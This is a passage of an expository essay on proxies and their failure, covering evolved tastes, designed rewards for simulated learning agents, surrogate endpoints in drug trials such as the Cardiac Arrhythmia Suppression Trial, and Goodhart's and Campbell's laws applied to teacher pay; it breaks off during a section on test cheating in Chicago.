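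The agent's information is more useful in the hunt, where the chances vary more, so the best push towards accepting is only 1/8 there and 3/8 for the steak within reach. Eating can't give both amounts of pleasure, but the agent gets the right push in both situations if eating gives a pleasure of 1/8 and refusing a steak it can see or smell brings a penalty of 1/4. Samuelson and Swinkels use this idea to explain why people struggle to ignore a bowl of cashews in front of them but seldom think about the ones in the cupboard, and why they put the bowl away before dinner.

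The explanation fits a familiar experience, but that fit isn't a strong test of the model. If the chances in the example are low enough that accepting is usually the worse choice, the same model implies that the best design rewards people for refusing the visible option. Samuelson and Swinkels give reasons to expect temptation to be more common, but these are based partly on introspection.

### Too few offspring to learn from

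Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that animals need evolved tastes because an individual has too few offspring to learn from its own results which acts produce them.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a minimal example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An animal that doesn't know the probabilities tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more offspring, and chooses at random if they tie. It commits to B, the worse option, one time in three.

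An animal with an inborn preference for A never makes this mistake. It averages 1.67 offspring, while one that experiments averages 1.56, not counting offspring from the trials. After 20 generations, the line with the preference would have grown about four times as much as the line that experiments. To reduce the risk of choosing B to about 1 per cent, the experimenter would need roughly 22 trials of each option, and would have more than 60 offspring before it settled on one.

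Food gives much more frequent feedback than offspring do. Robson describes an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two options whose chances of a reward they didn't know. The birds came within 5 per cent of the best possible result. Animals can therefore learn where to find food, if they already want it. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson shows that an individual with a simple rule of thumb and a utility function based on expected offspring can adapt to any unknown set of chances in such a problem without forming beliefs about probabilities.

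In this argument, a taste lets an animal rely on the experience of many ancestors instead of its own. Robson compares tastes to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to the last positions it looked ahead to. Programmers could derive those scores from many complete games. An animal's foresight also ends long before its grandchildren are born, and it judges the outcomes it can foresee by its tastes.

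Tastes also take less to specify than fixed responses. To choose between any two of 100 foods, an animal without tastes would need an inborn answer for each of the 4,950 pairs, while an animal with tastes needs only 100 values and the ability to compare two of them.

### Ancestral and local knowledge

Robson's argument explains why animals inherit some information about what is good for them, but they have to learn other things for themselves, such as where the food is today. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask how an animal can act on both kinds of information. They describe a long process of selection metaphorically, as nature choosing a utility function for each individual.

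A desire for offspring alone would be enough if individuals were born knowing everything that could be learned from their ancestors' history, but Rayo and Robson reject this as unrealistic. For example, people aren't born knowing that a child benefits if its parents have compatible immune systems, but compatible partners seem to smell good to them. Selection could also specify the best act for every circumstance, but the list would be immense, and an animal that can draw its own conclusions is probably more efficient. The remaining possibility is that individuals inherit a utility function that incorporates the ancestral information, and maximize that function using what they know about their surroundings.

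Suppose an animal has to decide how much of something to eat, x, and its fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best amount. Ancestral experience points to an amount a, with variance v_a, and the animal's own information points to an amount l, with variance v_l. The best choice is an average of a and l, weighted by how precise each is. An animal that knows only l will make that choice if its utility is

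U = fitness − (v_l / v_a) · (x − a)².

The weight on the second term is the variance of the individual's information divided by that of the ancestral information, so it plays the same role as t/s in the illustration above. If a is 100 grams, l is 200 grams and the ancestral information is three times as precise as the individual's, the weight is 3 and the animal eats 125 grams. Both models predict that an animal will have stronger tastes where its own information is poor.

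The models differ in how well the animal chooses. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the animal misreads its signals, and a taste corrects only some of the resulting errors. In Rayo and Robson's model, the animal interprets its own information correctly and lacks only the ancestral information, so the right utility function leads it to the best choice possible with both kinds of information. Rayo and Robson prove this for a wider class of problems, but they assume, among other things, that selection can shape the utility function as finely as the problem requires. Samuelson and Swinkels are more realistic about this, and their model can explain self-control problems that Rayo and Robson's leaves out.

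Fear can differ from an estimate of risk. Rayo and Robson say that hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers have to cross so many. Their explanation is that there is seldom a good reason to approach a bear, so the choice should rest on ancestral information, whereas crossing a river is often worthwhile and the hiker can judge the conditions on the spot.

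Samuelson and Swinkels offer a different reason why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. They imagine a swamp where one visit in 1,000 ends in a fatal snake bite, and a poisonous mushroom that kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the others ill. Eating the mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp, but most people who eat it survive and learn to avoid it, while people who cross the swamp get no warning before the fatal bite.

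Rayo and Robson cite experiments in which monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey react with fear, but learned to fear flowers much less readily. This suggests that inheritance affects what monkeys learn to fear. The experiments don't show whether snakes are special because ancestral information about them is precise or because individuals can't safely learn about them.

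### Simulated planners with designed rewards

The models above are mathematical, and their everyday examples are mostly anecdotes. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested a similar idea on simulated agents that learn and plan to maximize a numerical reward. Designers usually make an agent's reward identical to their own goal for it. The researchers instead searched for the reward that led the agent to best achieve the designer's goal. A related paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes this search in evolutionary terms, with evolutionary success in place of the designer's goal.

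In the first experiment, a simulated bird moved through a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and reaching a worm could take up to eight steps. If eating was its only reward and the worm was beyond its planning range, no plan it could consider led to a reward, so it moved at random.

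The designed reward also included a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in the same situation, so the bird explored systematically until a worm came within range of its planning. Sorg and colleagues tuned the balance between eating and novelty separately for each planning depth. Compared with the designer's own goal, the designed reward made no difference to birds that couldn't plan at all or could plan eight or more steps ahead, but it helped those in between a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further. As with the best y, the benefit disappeared once the agent had no relevant limits.

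In a second experiment, the bird could plan without limit but couldn't see a worm until it reached it.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 600 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.9 |
| Best designed reward | 7,450 |
| Remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 11,530 |

The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating. The bird rewarded mainly for novelty ate thousands of times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating them, which did much worse than a bird moving at random.

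These results show that an agent with limited means can serve a goal better by wanting something else, but the researchers gave the designed reward considerable help. They built the foraging worlds, chose to reward novelty because they expected it to help, and tuned the weights by simulating the agent repeatedly. Selection also tries many variants, but it needs generations to do so. Sorg and colleagues also used a standard control problem they hadn't designed, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Adding a reward for height helped at all but the coarsest settings they tried.

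The tuned weights also worked in some new surroundings. One simulated world had a dark room in which the bird couldn't tell where it was, and another had a fan that blew it away from the worm. In both, the bird did best by avoiding the place where its predictions failed, so a reward tuned for the dark room worked almost as well in the windy world. It yielded 7,820 worms per 100,000 steps there, compared with 8,060 for a reward tuned for the windy world itself.

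### When surroundings change

A change that removes the reason for a taste is more harmful, especially to the animals that benefited most from the taste. In the illustration, an animal with very noisy information did best with a taste for food of y = 0.4. Suppose that eating now reduces its chance of success by 10 points on average instead of adding 10, but the animal keeps its taste. It loses 4.6 points compared with never eating, while an animal without the taste loses only 0.6. For an animal with good information, whose best taste was only 0.025, the taste makes little difference.

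Biologists call a habitat an ecological trap when an animal chooses it but does worse there than it would have done elsewhere. Animals often have to judge a habitat by indirect signs. Migratory birds, for example, have little time to pick a breeding site, and *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* (2011) lists vegetation, food and the presence of other birds among the signs that migratory animals may use. Some aquatic insects are attracted to surfaces that reflect polarized light. According to *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, roads and buildings can reflect such light more strongly than streams do, so the insects lay their eggs there and the eggs die. This resembles extremal failure, because the insects still follow the sign when it is so strong that it no longer indicates water.

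Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, measured a trap in the laboratory. They kept two-spotted spider mites for ten generations, selecting them by their choice of host plant in three different ways, and measured how well the choice served the mites before and after. The mites chose cucumber over tomato at the start and still did after ten generations, although cucumber had become the worse choice for them. The trap emerged from adaptation during the experiment, without any human development of the habitat.

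This result also qualifies Samuelson and Swinkels's claim that selection can adjust tastes fairly easily. Mortier and Bonte selected directly on the mites' choices for ten generations and observed no evolution in those choices. Ten generations is a short time for evolution, but people can change an environment even faster. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that selection often can't keep up with such changes, so a population's survival may depend on learning. But in some traps an animal chooses only once in its life, so it can't learn from its mistake.

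Humans have outdated tastes too. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) cites a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations as a sign that selection is correcting people's susceptibility to it. He says any such correction will take generations. Samuelson and Swinkels advise people to treat a strong urge as evidence that an act served their ancestors well, unless they know that the relevant conditions have changed. For instance, the urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter is a poor guide for someone who doesn't expect a famine.

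Whether the mismatch is a loss also depends on whose goal we judge it by. Birth control separates sex from reproduction and, as Ainslie notes, increases welfare while reducing the number of offspring. If success means leaving as many descendants as possible, this is a clear case of proxy failure. But people who want a good life and two children have lost nothing they care about, because they never had that goal.

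## Drug trials that measure a marker instead of survival

An animal has too few offspring to learn which actions produce them, but medical researchers can find out whether a drug prolongs life by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others, then counting the deaths. For many diseases this takes years, and people who are ill now have to choose a treatment without knowing the result. Researchers therefore often measure something that changes sooner, such as cholesterol or the size of a tumour.

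### What a surrogate endpoint saves

A *clinical endpoint* directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier measure, often called a marker, that researchers use to predict a drug's effect on the clinical endpoint. When a trial measures a marker instead of survival, survival is the target and the marker is the proxy.

Suppose 10 per cent of untreated patients die within five years, and a new drug would reduce this to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group, followed for five years. If the drug also shifts a marker by half a standard deviation within three months, 63 patients in each group are enough to detect the shift. Researchers could therefore test about 50 drugs by their effect on the marker with as many patients as one survival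 trial needs.

Regulators treat markers differently depending on the evidence for them. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a validated surrogate, such as LDL cholesterol for the risk of heart attacks and strokes, as grounds for ordinary approval. Drug developers also use markers that lack such evidence, such as how far patients with certain lung and rare diseases can walk in six minutes. No study has established that this distance explains how the patients later fare.

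### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. According to the standard account quoted in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone stops it. Survivors with many extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had good reason to worry. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so it seemed to follow that they would save lives.

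*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in patients with existing heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing irregular heartbeats prevented sudden death.

The investigators enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable monitor. Each patient first tried a drug openly, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main comparison, which ensured that the drugs worked on the marker in these patients. The investigators then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors who was getting which.

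In 1989 an interim analysis found more deaths on the drugs, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial after an average follow-up of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the risk of death from arrhythmia as 3.6 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, and the risk of death from any cause as 2.5 times as high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators' full report in 1991, which counted some further deaths, listed them by cause:

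| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Within ten months, 8.3 per cent of patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.5 per cent on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 people treated. Arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about equally common in both groups, but were more often fatal in patients taking the drugs. A follow-up trial compared a third drug, moricizine, with placebo. The investigators stopped it early too, because of deaths and cardiac arrests among patients taking the drug.

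Philosophers of medicine often cite the trial to show that statistical evidence is more reliable than reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* presents Holman's argument that the case is too distorted by the drug companies' financial interests to support that conclusion. The early safety data partly fit his view, since a careful argument from mechanisms would have taken them into account.

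The trial enrolled only heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats, yet doctors have since avoided flecainide in patients with quite different heart conditions. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that the trial provides no direct evidence about those patients.

### Why a marker can predict death without carrying the drug's effect

The following diagram shows what may have gone wrong. Each arrow is a possible cause.

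```
           damaged heart muscle
              |            |
              v            v
drug --> extra beats --> death
  |                        ^
  +------------------------+
```

Damage to the heart muscle is enough to explain why extra beats predict death. A badly damaged heart produces more extra beats and is also more likely to fail, so patients with many extra beats would die sooner even if the beats did no harm. In that case, suppressing the beats would remove a sign of the damage without repairing it.

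Even if extra beats do cause some deaths, a drug can also cause death without acting through them, as the lower arrow shows. Encainide and flecainide block the channels through which sodium enters heart cells, and this affects how electrical signals travel through the whole heart as well as how often extra beats occur. Because the lower arrow represents an effect of the drug, no study of untreated patients, of any size, could have revealed it. This is causal failure, because the doctors' intervention changed the relation between extra beats and death that they relied on.

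### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which a marker can stand in for the outcome. Let T be the treatment, S the marker and Y the outcome. The central requirement is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

A marker can stand in for survival in a drug trial only if, once we know a patient's marker value, also knowing whether they took the drug doesn't help us predict how long they will live. If that holds, the marker reflects the drug's entire effect on survival.

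The criterion is hard to verify because checking it requires the survival data that the marker was supposed to make unnecessary. It also requires showing that the drug has no effect on survival that bypasses the marker. A trial with 3,200 patients in each group, like the one above, measures the difference in death rates only to within about 1.4 percentage points. It could easily miss a bypassing effect of one point, which would cancel half the benefit. A marker that passes the test for one drug may also fail it for the next, which may have side effects of its own.

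*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden differences between patients can also make the criterion fail, even if the drug's whole effect passes through the marker. Suppose a drug suppresses extra heartbeats and does nothing else, and the extra beats are a harmless sign of heart damage. On placebo, the patients with few extra beats mostly have sound hearts. On the drug, they also include people with damaged hearts whose extra beats have been suppressed. Among patients with few extra beats, the death rate will therefore be higher on the drug than on placebo, and a researcher who compares the two groups may wrongly conclude that the drug causes deaths.

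### A drug that improves the marker and shortens life

Statisticians call it a *surrogate paradox* when a drug improves a marker, and patients with better markers tend to have better outcomes, but the drug still makes outcomes worse. Here is an example with 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good marker | 400 | 700 |
| Patients with a poor marker | 600 | 300 |
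| Average survival with a good marker | 10 years | 8 years |
| Average survival with a poor marker | 6 years | 4 years |
| Average survival of all patients | 7.6 years | 6.8 years |

The drug gives a good marker to 300 more patients per 1,000, and in both groups patients with a good marker live four years longer than the rest. Suppose the marker causes all of that difference. Someone who had seen only the marker results would expect the drug to add 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 years of life on average. But the drug also takes two years off every patient's life through another mechanism, so on average it shortens life by 0.8 years.

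*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Patients with better markers must do at least as well as those with worse ones, the drug must not worsen the distribution of markers across the group, and at any given level of the marker, patients on the drug must do at least as well as patients on placebo. The third condition is less strict than Prentice's because it allows the drug to help in ways the marker doesn't capture. The drug in the table meets the first two conditions but violates the third, which researchers can't check from the marker alone.

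If the drug shortened life by one year through the other route instead of two, it would add 0.2 years on average. The marker would correctly indicate a benefit but overstate its size. Most patients could still be worse off. If the drug worsened nobody's marker, the 300 patients whose marker it improved would gain three years each, and the other 700 would lose one year each. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) examines cases like this, in which a drug harms some people even though it worsens nobody's marker and improving the marker harms nobody.

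The paradox can also arise when the drug affects survival only through the marker. Suppose the drug improves the marker in 60 per cent of patients, but a better marker shortens these patients' lives by a year. In the other 40 per cent, a better marker would add five years, but the drug doesn't change it. Improving everyone's marker would then lengthen life by 1.4 years on average, while the drug shortens it by 0.6 years. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) concludes more generally that researchers can't exclude the paradox just by knowing that a better marker improves the outcome on average. They also need to know which patients' markers the drug changes.

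### Markers that have held up

None of this means that markers usually mislead. In 1992, after the AIDS crisis had made the harm of waiting obvious, the FDA created *accelerated approval*, which lets it approve a drug for a serious condition based on the drug's effect on a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Kaltenboeck and her colleagues say the successes include the early HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia.

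Waiting for survival data can also harm patients. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated what would have happened if older Americans had received new cancer drugs only after the confirmatory trials. They studied 90 drug uses, or indications, that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, received these treatments early, and together they gained about 76,000 years of life.

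Three of the 90 uses accounted for 68 per cent of the years of life gained, while 41 brought no gain. Melanoma patients gained about 19 months on average, and breast cancer patients about 19 days. The early treatments cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year of life gained. Waiting for survival data would have saved money and spared many people useless treatment, but some melanoma patients would have lost more than a year of life.

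A marker can also succeed for one disease and fail for another, even with the same drug. Pembrolizumab for the more common type of lung cancer was among the three uses with the largest gains. But the FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of 31 cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval, includes pembrolizumab for small-cell lung cancer and for stomach cancer.

### Combining several markers

The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues proposed the *surrogate index*, which combines many early measures into one prediction of the later outcome. Researchers first use old records to estimate how the outcome depends on those measures,

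μ(s) = E[Y | S = s],

where S now stands for the whole set. They then compare the average value of μ(S) in the treated and untreated groups of a new experiment, and take the difference as the estimated long-term effect.

Additional measures can reveal harm that a single marker misses. Suppose the two years that the drug in the table subtracts from survival are due to kidney damage, which a blood test detects within a month. An index that includes the blood test will add 1.2 years for the original marker, subtract two for the kidney damage, and correctly predict a net loss of 0.8 years.

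*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's three assumptions. The experiment must assign treatments without bias, the early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion, and the measures must relate to the outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment. The second assumption becomes more plausible as researchers add measures, but hidden differences between people can still violate it.

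Companies widely use surrogate indices to judge experiments on their customers, and they can check the predictions later. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a test in which the index, using only the first month or so of data, gave estimates that researchers could not distinguish from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. The index's accuracy is encouraging, but a new drug can act on the body in ways that no earlier treatment did, so old medical records may be a less reliable guide than old sales records.

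### How many approvals were confirmed

Two recent studies followed cancer drugs after accelerated approval. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked for improvements in survival or quality of life, while Naci and colleagues looked only at survival.

| | Liu and colleagues: 46 uses approved 2013–2017 | Naci and colleagues: 90 uses approved 2012–2020 |
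|---|---|---|
| Benefit found | 20 (43%) | 27 (30%) |
| No benefit found | 19 (41%) | 30 (33%) |
| Not known | 7 (15%) | 33 (37%) |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) | 51 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) | 16 (18%) |
| Confirmatory trial still running | 7 (15%) | 23 (26%) |

In both studies, the FDA converted more uses to regular approval than had shown a benefit, often based on another marker. Liu and colleagues examined 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023. Nineteen were based on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on how many tumours shrank, sometimes combined with how long the shrinkage lasted. In the remaining case, a drug gained regular approval although its confirmatory trial was negative.

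A drug may help patients even if a trial finds no benefit. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), which reports the study by Liu and colleagues, acknowledges that a larger or longer trial might detect an effect. Survival is also harder to interpret in slow-growing cancers, because patients often go on to other treatments that affect how long they live. Cliff therefore recommends giving more weight to quality of life in those cancers. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, a hostile reply to the study, says it is no surprise that many conversions to regular approval lacked evidence of longer survival. That is a fair point about how the FDA applies its rules, but it leaves open whether the drugs will help patients.

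A long delay before a drug gains regular approval is a reason for caution. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually gained regular approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their confirmatory trials soonest.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study of 50 non-cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval. The FDA had converted 19 to regular approval, 28 still had accelerated approval, and three had lost it.

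### Regulation since 2022

The FDA's approval of aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in June 2021 led to demands for stricter rules. Three of the agency's outside advisers resigned over the decision because the evidence that the drug helped patients was so uncertain. The following year, federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials that were behind schedule.

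In late 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also made withdrawals faster and required companies to report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA has since said that a drug's label must describe the uncertainty about its benefits, and that it prefers randomized trials for cancer drugs.

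In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, on when a confirmatory trial counts as under way. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the company must have started enrolling patients, have a realistic completion date and show progress towards it. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval*, mentions possible exceptions for some rare diseases, where starting a trial before approval is hard.

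According to BioSpace's *Drug pricing watchdog calls for increased transparency into FDA’s accelerated approval decisions*, Emond told Reuters in April 2026 that some people worry about tougher standards of evidence holding back promising drugs, while others object to FDA approvals based on weak evidence. The new rules also don't cover much of the FDA's reliance on markers. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint. Accelerated approval at least requires the company to run a confirmatory trial.

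## Paying teachers by test scores

If a school system pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, it is using the scores as a proxy for what the pupils learn. The teachers then have a reason to raise the scores in whatever way takes the least effort. Teachers can find out how their employer will judge them and change how they teach, whereas a patient's cholesterol level doesn't change because a regulator relies on it. In the 1970s an economist described a similar response in central banking, and a psychologist described one in public services.

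### Monetary targets

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money, which looked easier to manage. These monetary targets were therefore proxies. There are several ways to count money, depending on which bank deposits one includes. According to Goodhart's account in *Goodhart's law*, each country tended to choose the count that had so far had the most stable relation to incomes, and hence to inflation. Economists at the Bank of England had been estimating equations for such relations for some time. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, recalls that a colleague had judged the equations accurate enough to guide policy, and then re-examines them in light of later experience.

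By 1975 many of the relations had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust could be expected to weaken them somewhat, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen. Gerald Bouey, the governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said that the bank gave up its monetary targets because they had stopped working.

Goodhart's evidence was this contrast between the chosen measures and the others. Part of the contrast could be an optimizer's curse, because the measure with the most stable record probably owed some of that stability to luck. But luck alone wouldn't make the chosen measure behave differently from the others once the policy was in place. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes a comparison by Andersen (1985) across several developed economies, which found the same difference between targeted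 and untargeted measures in each country.

Goodhart relates his law to the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their behaviour when the policy that governs them changes, so a relation observed under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Goodhart considers his law a little more general, because the authorities may change their behaviour too. Once they have announced a target, they want to be able to say they met it, and may overlook signs that someone is manipulating the figures.

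### Campbell's two laws

Campbell's law about the corruption of social indicators is the first of two pessimistic laws he stated in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The second is that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more likely it is to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Either effect can occur without the other. A clerk can invent figures while treating clients as before, or report honest figures while helping only the clients who improve them. According to Manheim, Campbell was looking at how measures distort behaviour, whereas Goodhart was looking at how conclusions about a system break down when its rules change.

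Campbell took most of his examples from American public services, and admitted that they were largely anecdotal. Where police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, apparently, some he had not committed. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place. Campbell also wrote that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the voting figures, although officials took far more precautions against fraud in elections. He thought the public was right, because jobs and money had long depended on the votes, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

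One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that higher scores on that test were exactly what they had agreed to produce. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but not once the scores themselves became the aim.

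### A teacher with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a theory of cases in which an employer wants an employee to do two things but can measure only one. They mention the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, which opponents feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours a week on tested skills and t₂ hours on everything else. The school pays a wage w plus a bonus b for each hour's worth of measured results, so ignoring luck, the teacher earns w + b·t₁. How tiring the work is depends only on the total hours, T = t₁ + t₂. The teacher likes the job enough to work 40 hours without any bonus, but finds each hour beyond that more tiring than the last. Together, the extra hours are as bad for the teacher as losing ½(T − 40)² pounds.

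A teacher on a flat wage works 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the school can ask for the division it wants. A bonus pays the teacher b for every hour moved from untested to tested work. Moving an hour takes no extra effort, so the teacher moves all of them, however small b is.

To work out what this costs, suppose the week's teaching is worth 100(√t₁ + √t₂) pounds. The first few hours on either task are then the most valuable, and the best split of 40 hours is 20 and 20. The last column shows the value of the teaching minus the cost of the extra effort. It leaves out the bonus, which only transfers money from the school to the teacher.

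| Bonus per hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value of teaching | Value minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | £894 | £894 |
| 1p | 40 | 0 | £632 | £632 |
| £5 | 45 | 0 | £671 | £658 |
| £7.27 | 47.3 | 0 | £688 | £661 |
| £20 | 60 | 0 | £775 | £575 |

The penny bonus reduces value by £262. Larger bonuses make the teacher work longer, but even the best one, about £7.27, leaves the result £233 worse than the flat wage does. The teacher would have to work 80 hours, all on tested skills, to produce as much value as in an ordinary 40-hour week. Holmström and Milgrom proved that when effort shifts this freely between tasks and teaching is worthless without the unmeasured task, a flat wage is the best contract of this form, even when the employee doesn't mind risk.

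The flat wage works so well because the teacher is willing to work without a bonus. If every hour were tiring, including the first, so that the cost was ½T², a teacher on a flat wage would do no work. With the best bonus, the teacher would work 13.6 hours on tested skills, for a net value of £276. A school whose teachers are often absent may be closer to this second case.

### When effort moves less freely

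Most teachers would not abandon everything else for a penny. Changing how one teaches takes effort, and some teachers care about what the test leaves out. Let s be the number of hours the teacher takes from untested work for each hour a bonus adds to tested work. In the table, a small bonus moved hours across one for one, so s was 1. If an hour is worth v₁ pounds in tested work and v₂ in untested work, each hour the bonus adds to tested work is worth v₁ − s·v₂ to the school. For a teacher who is indifferent to risk, that is also the best bonus:

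b* = v₁ − s·v₂.

Suppose both kinds of work are worth £10 an hour. If s is 0, the tasks don't compete and the best bonus is £10. The best bonus falls to £5 if s is 0.5, and to zero if s is 1. The tasks can also support each other, as when teaching children to read makes it easier to teach them history. Then s is negative, and at −0.5 the best bonus is £15, which is more than the tested work is worth by itself.

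Test scores also depend partly on luck, and a teacher who dislikes risk has to be compensated for it. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula this shrinks the bonus further, to

b* = (v₁ − s·v₂) / (1 + r·σ²·K),

where r measures the teacher's dislike of risk, σ² the variance due to luck, and K how quickly additional tested work becomes tiring. Noise in the proxy and substitution between the tasks are thus separate reasons for a weak bonus. A longer exam may reduce the noise, but if it covers the same skills, it won't make teachers any less likely to neglect the others.

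John and colleagues report that economists were long puzzled by how many companies pay fixed wages, and that the explanation is the risk of proxy failure. Economists have tended to treat a practice's survival in competitive markets as evidence that it is efficient. That inference is weaker for state schools, because they seldom go bankrupt for paying teachers badly or rewarding the wrong thing. Experiments are needed to determine whether s is positive or negative for teachers.

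### Prizes in Kenya

Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer tested a bonus scheme in rural Kenya and reported the results in *Teacher Incentives* (2010). They randomly chose 50 of 100 primary schools to take part. Teachers of the upper grades in these schools could win prizes worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary if their school's district exam results were among the best or most improved. The scheme gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exam, to stop schools from keeping weak pupils at home.

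More pupils took the exams, and in the second year pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than pupils in the other schools, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. The researchers also gave pupils a different exam that didn't count towards the prizes, and pupils in the prize schools did no better on it.

Teachers' attendance didn't improve, nor did they set more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the exams. The gains did not last after the prizes ended. This suggests that pupils learned how to take one exam and little else. Scores on the other exam did not fall, however, so this was not proxy failure in the sense of making the target worse. The teachers seem to have added coaching to their ordinary work, and the main loss was the money spent on prizes and the time spent on coaching.

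### Cheating in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began using an existing multiple-choice test to decide which pupils would move up a grade and which schools would go on probation. A school faced probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. Teachers usually gave the test to their own classes, so they could tell pupils the answers or change wrong answers on the answer sheets afterwards.

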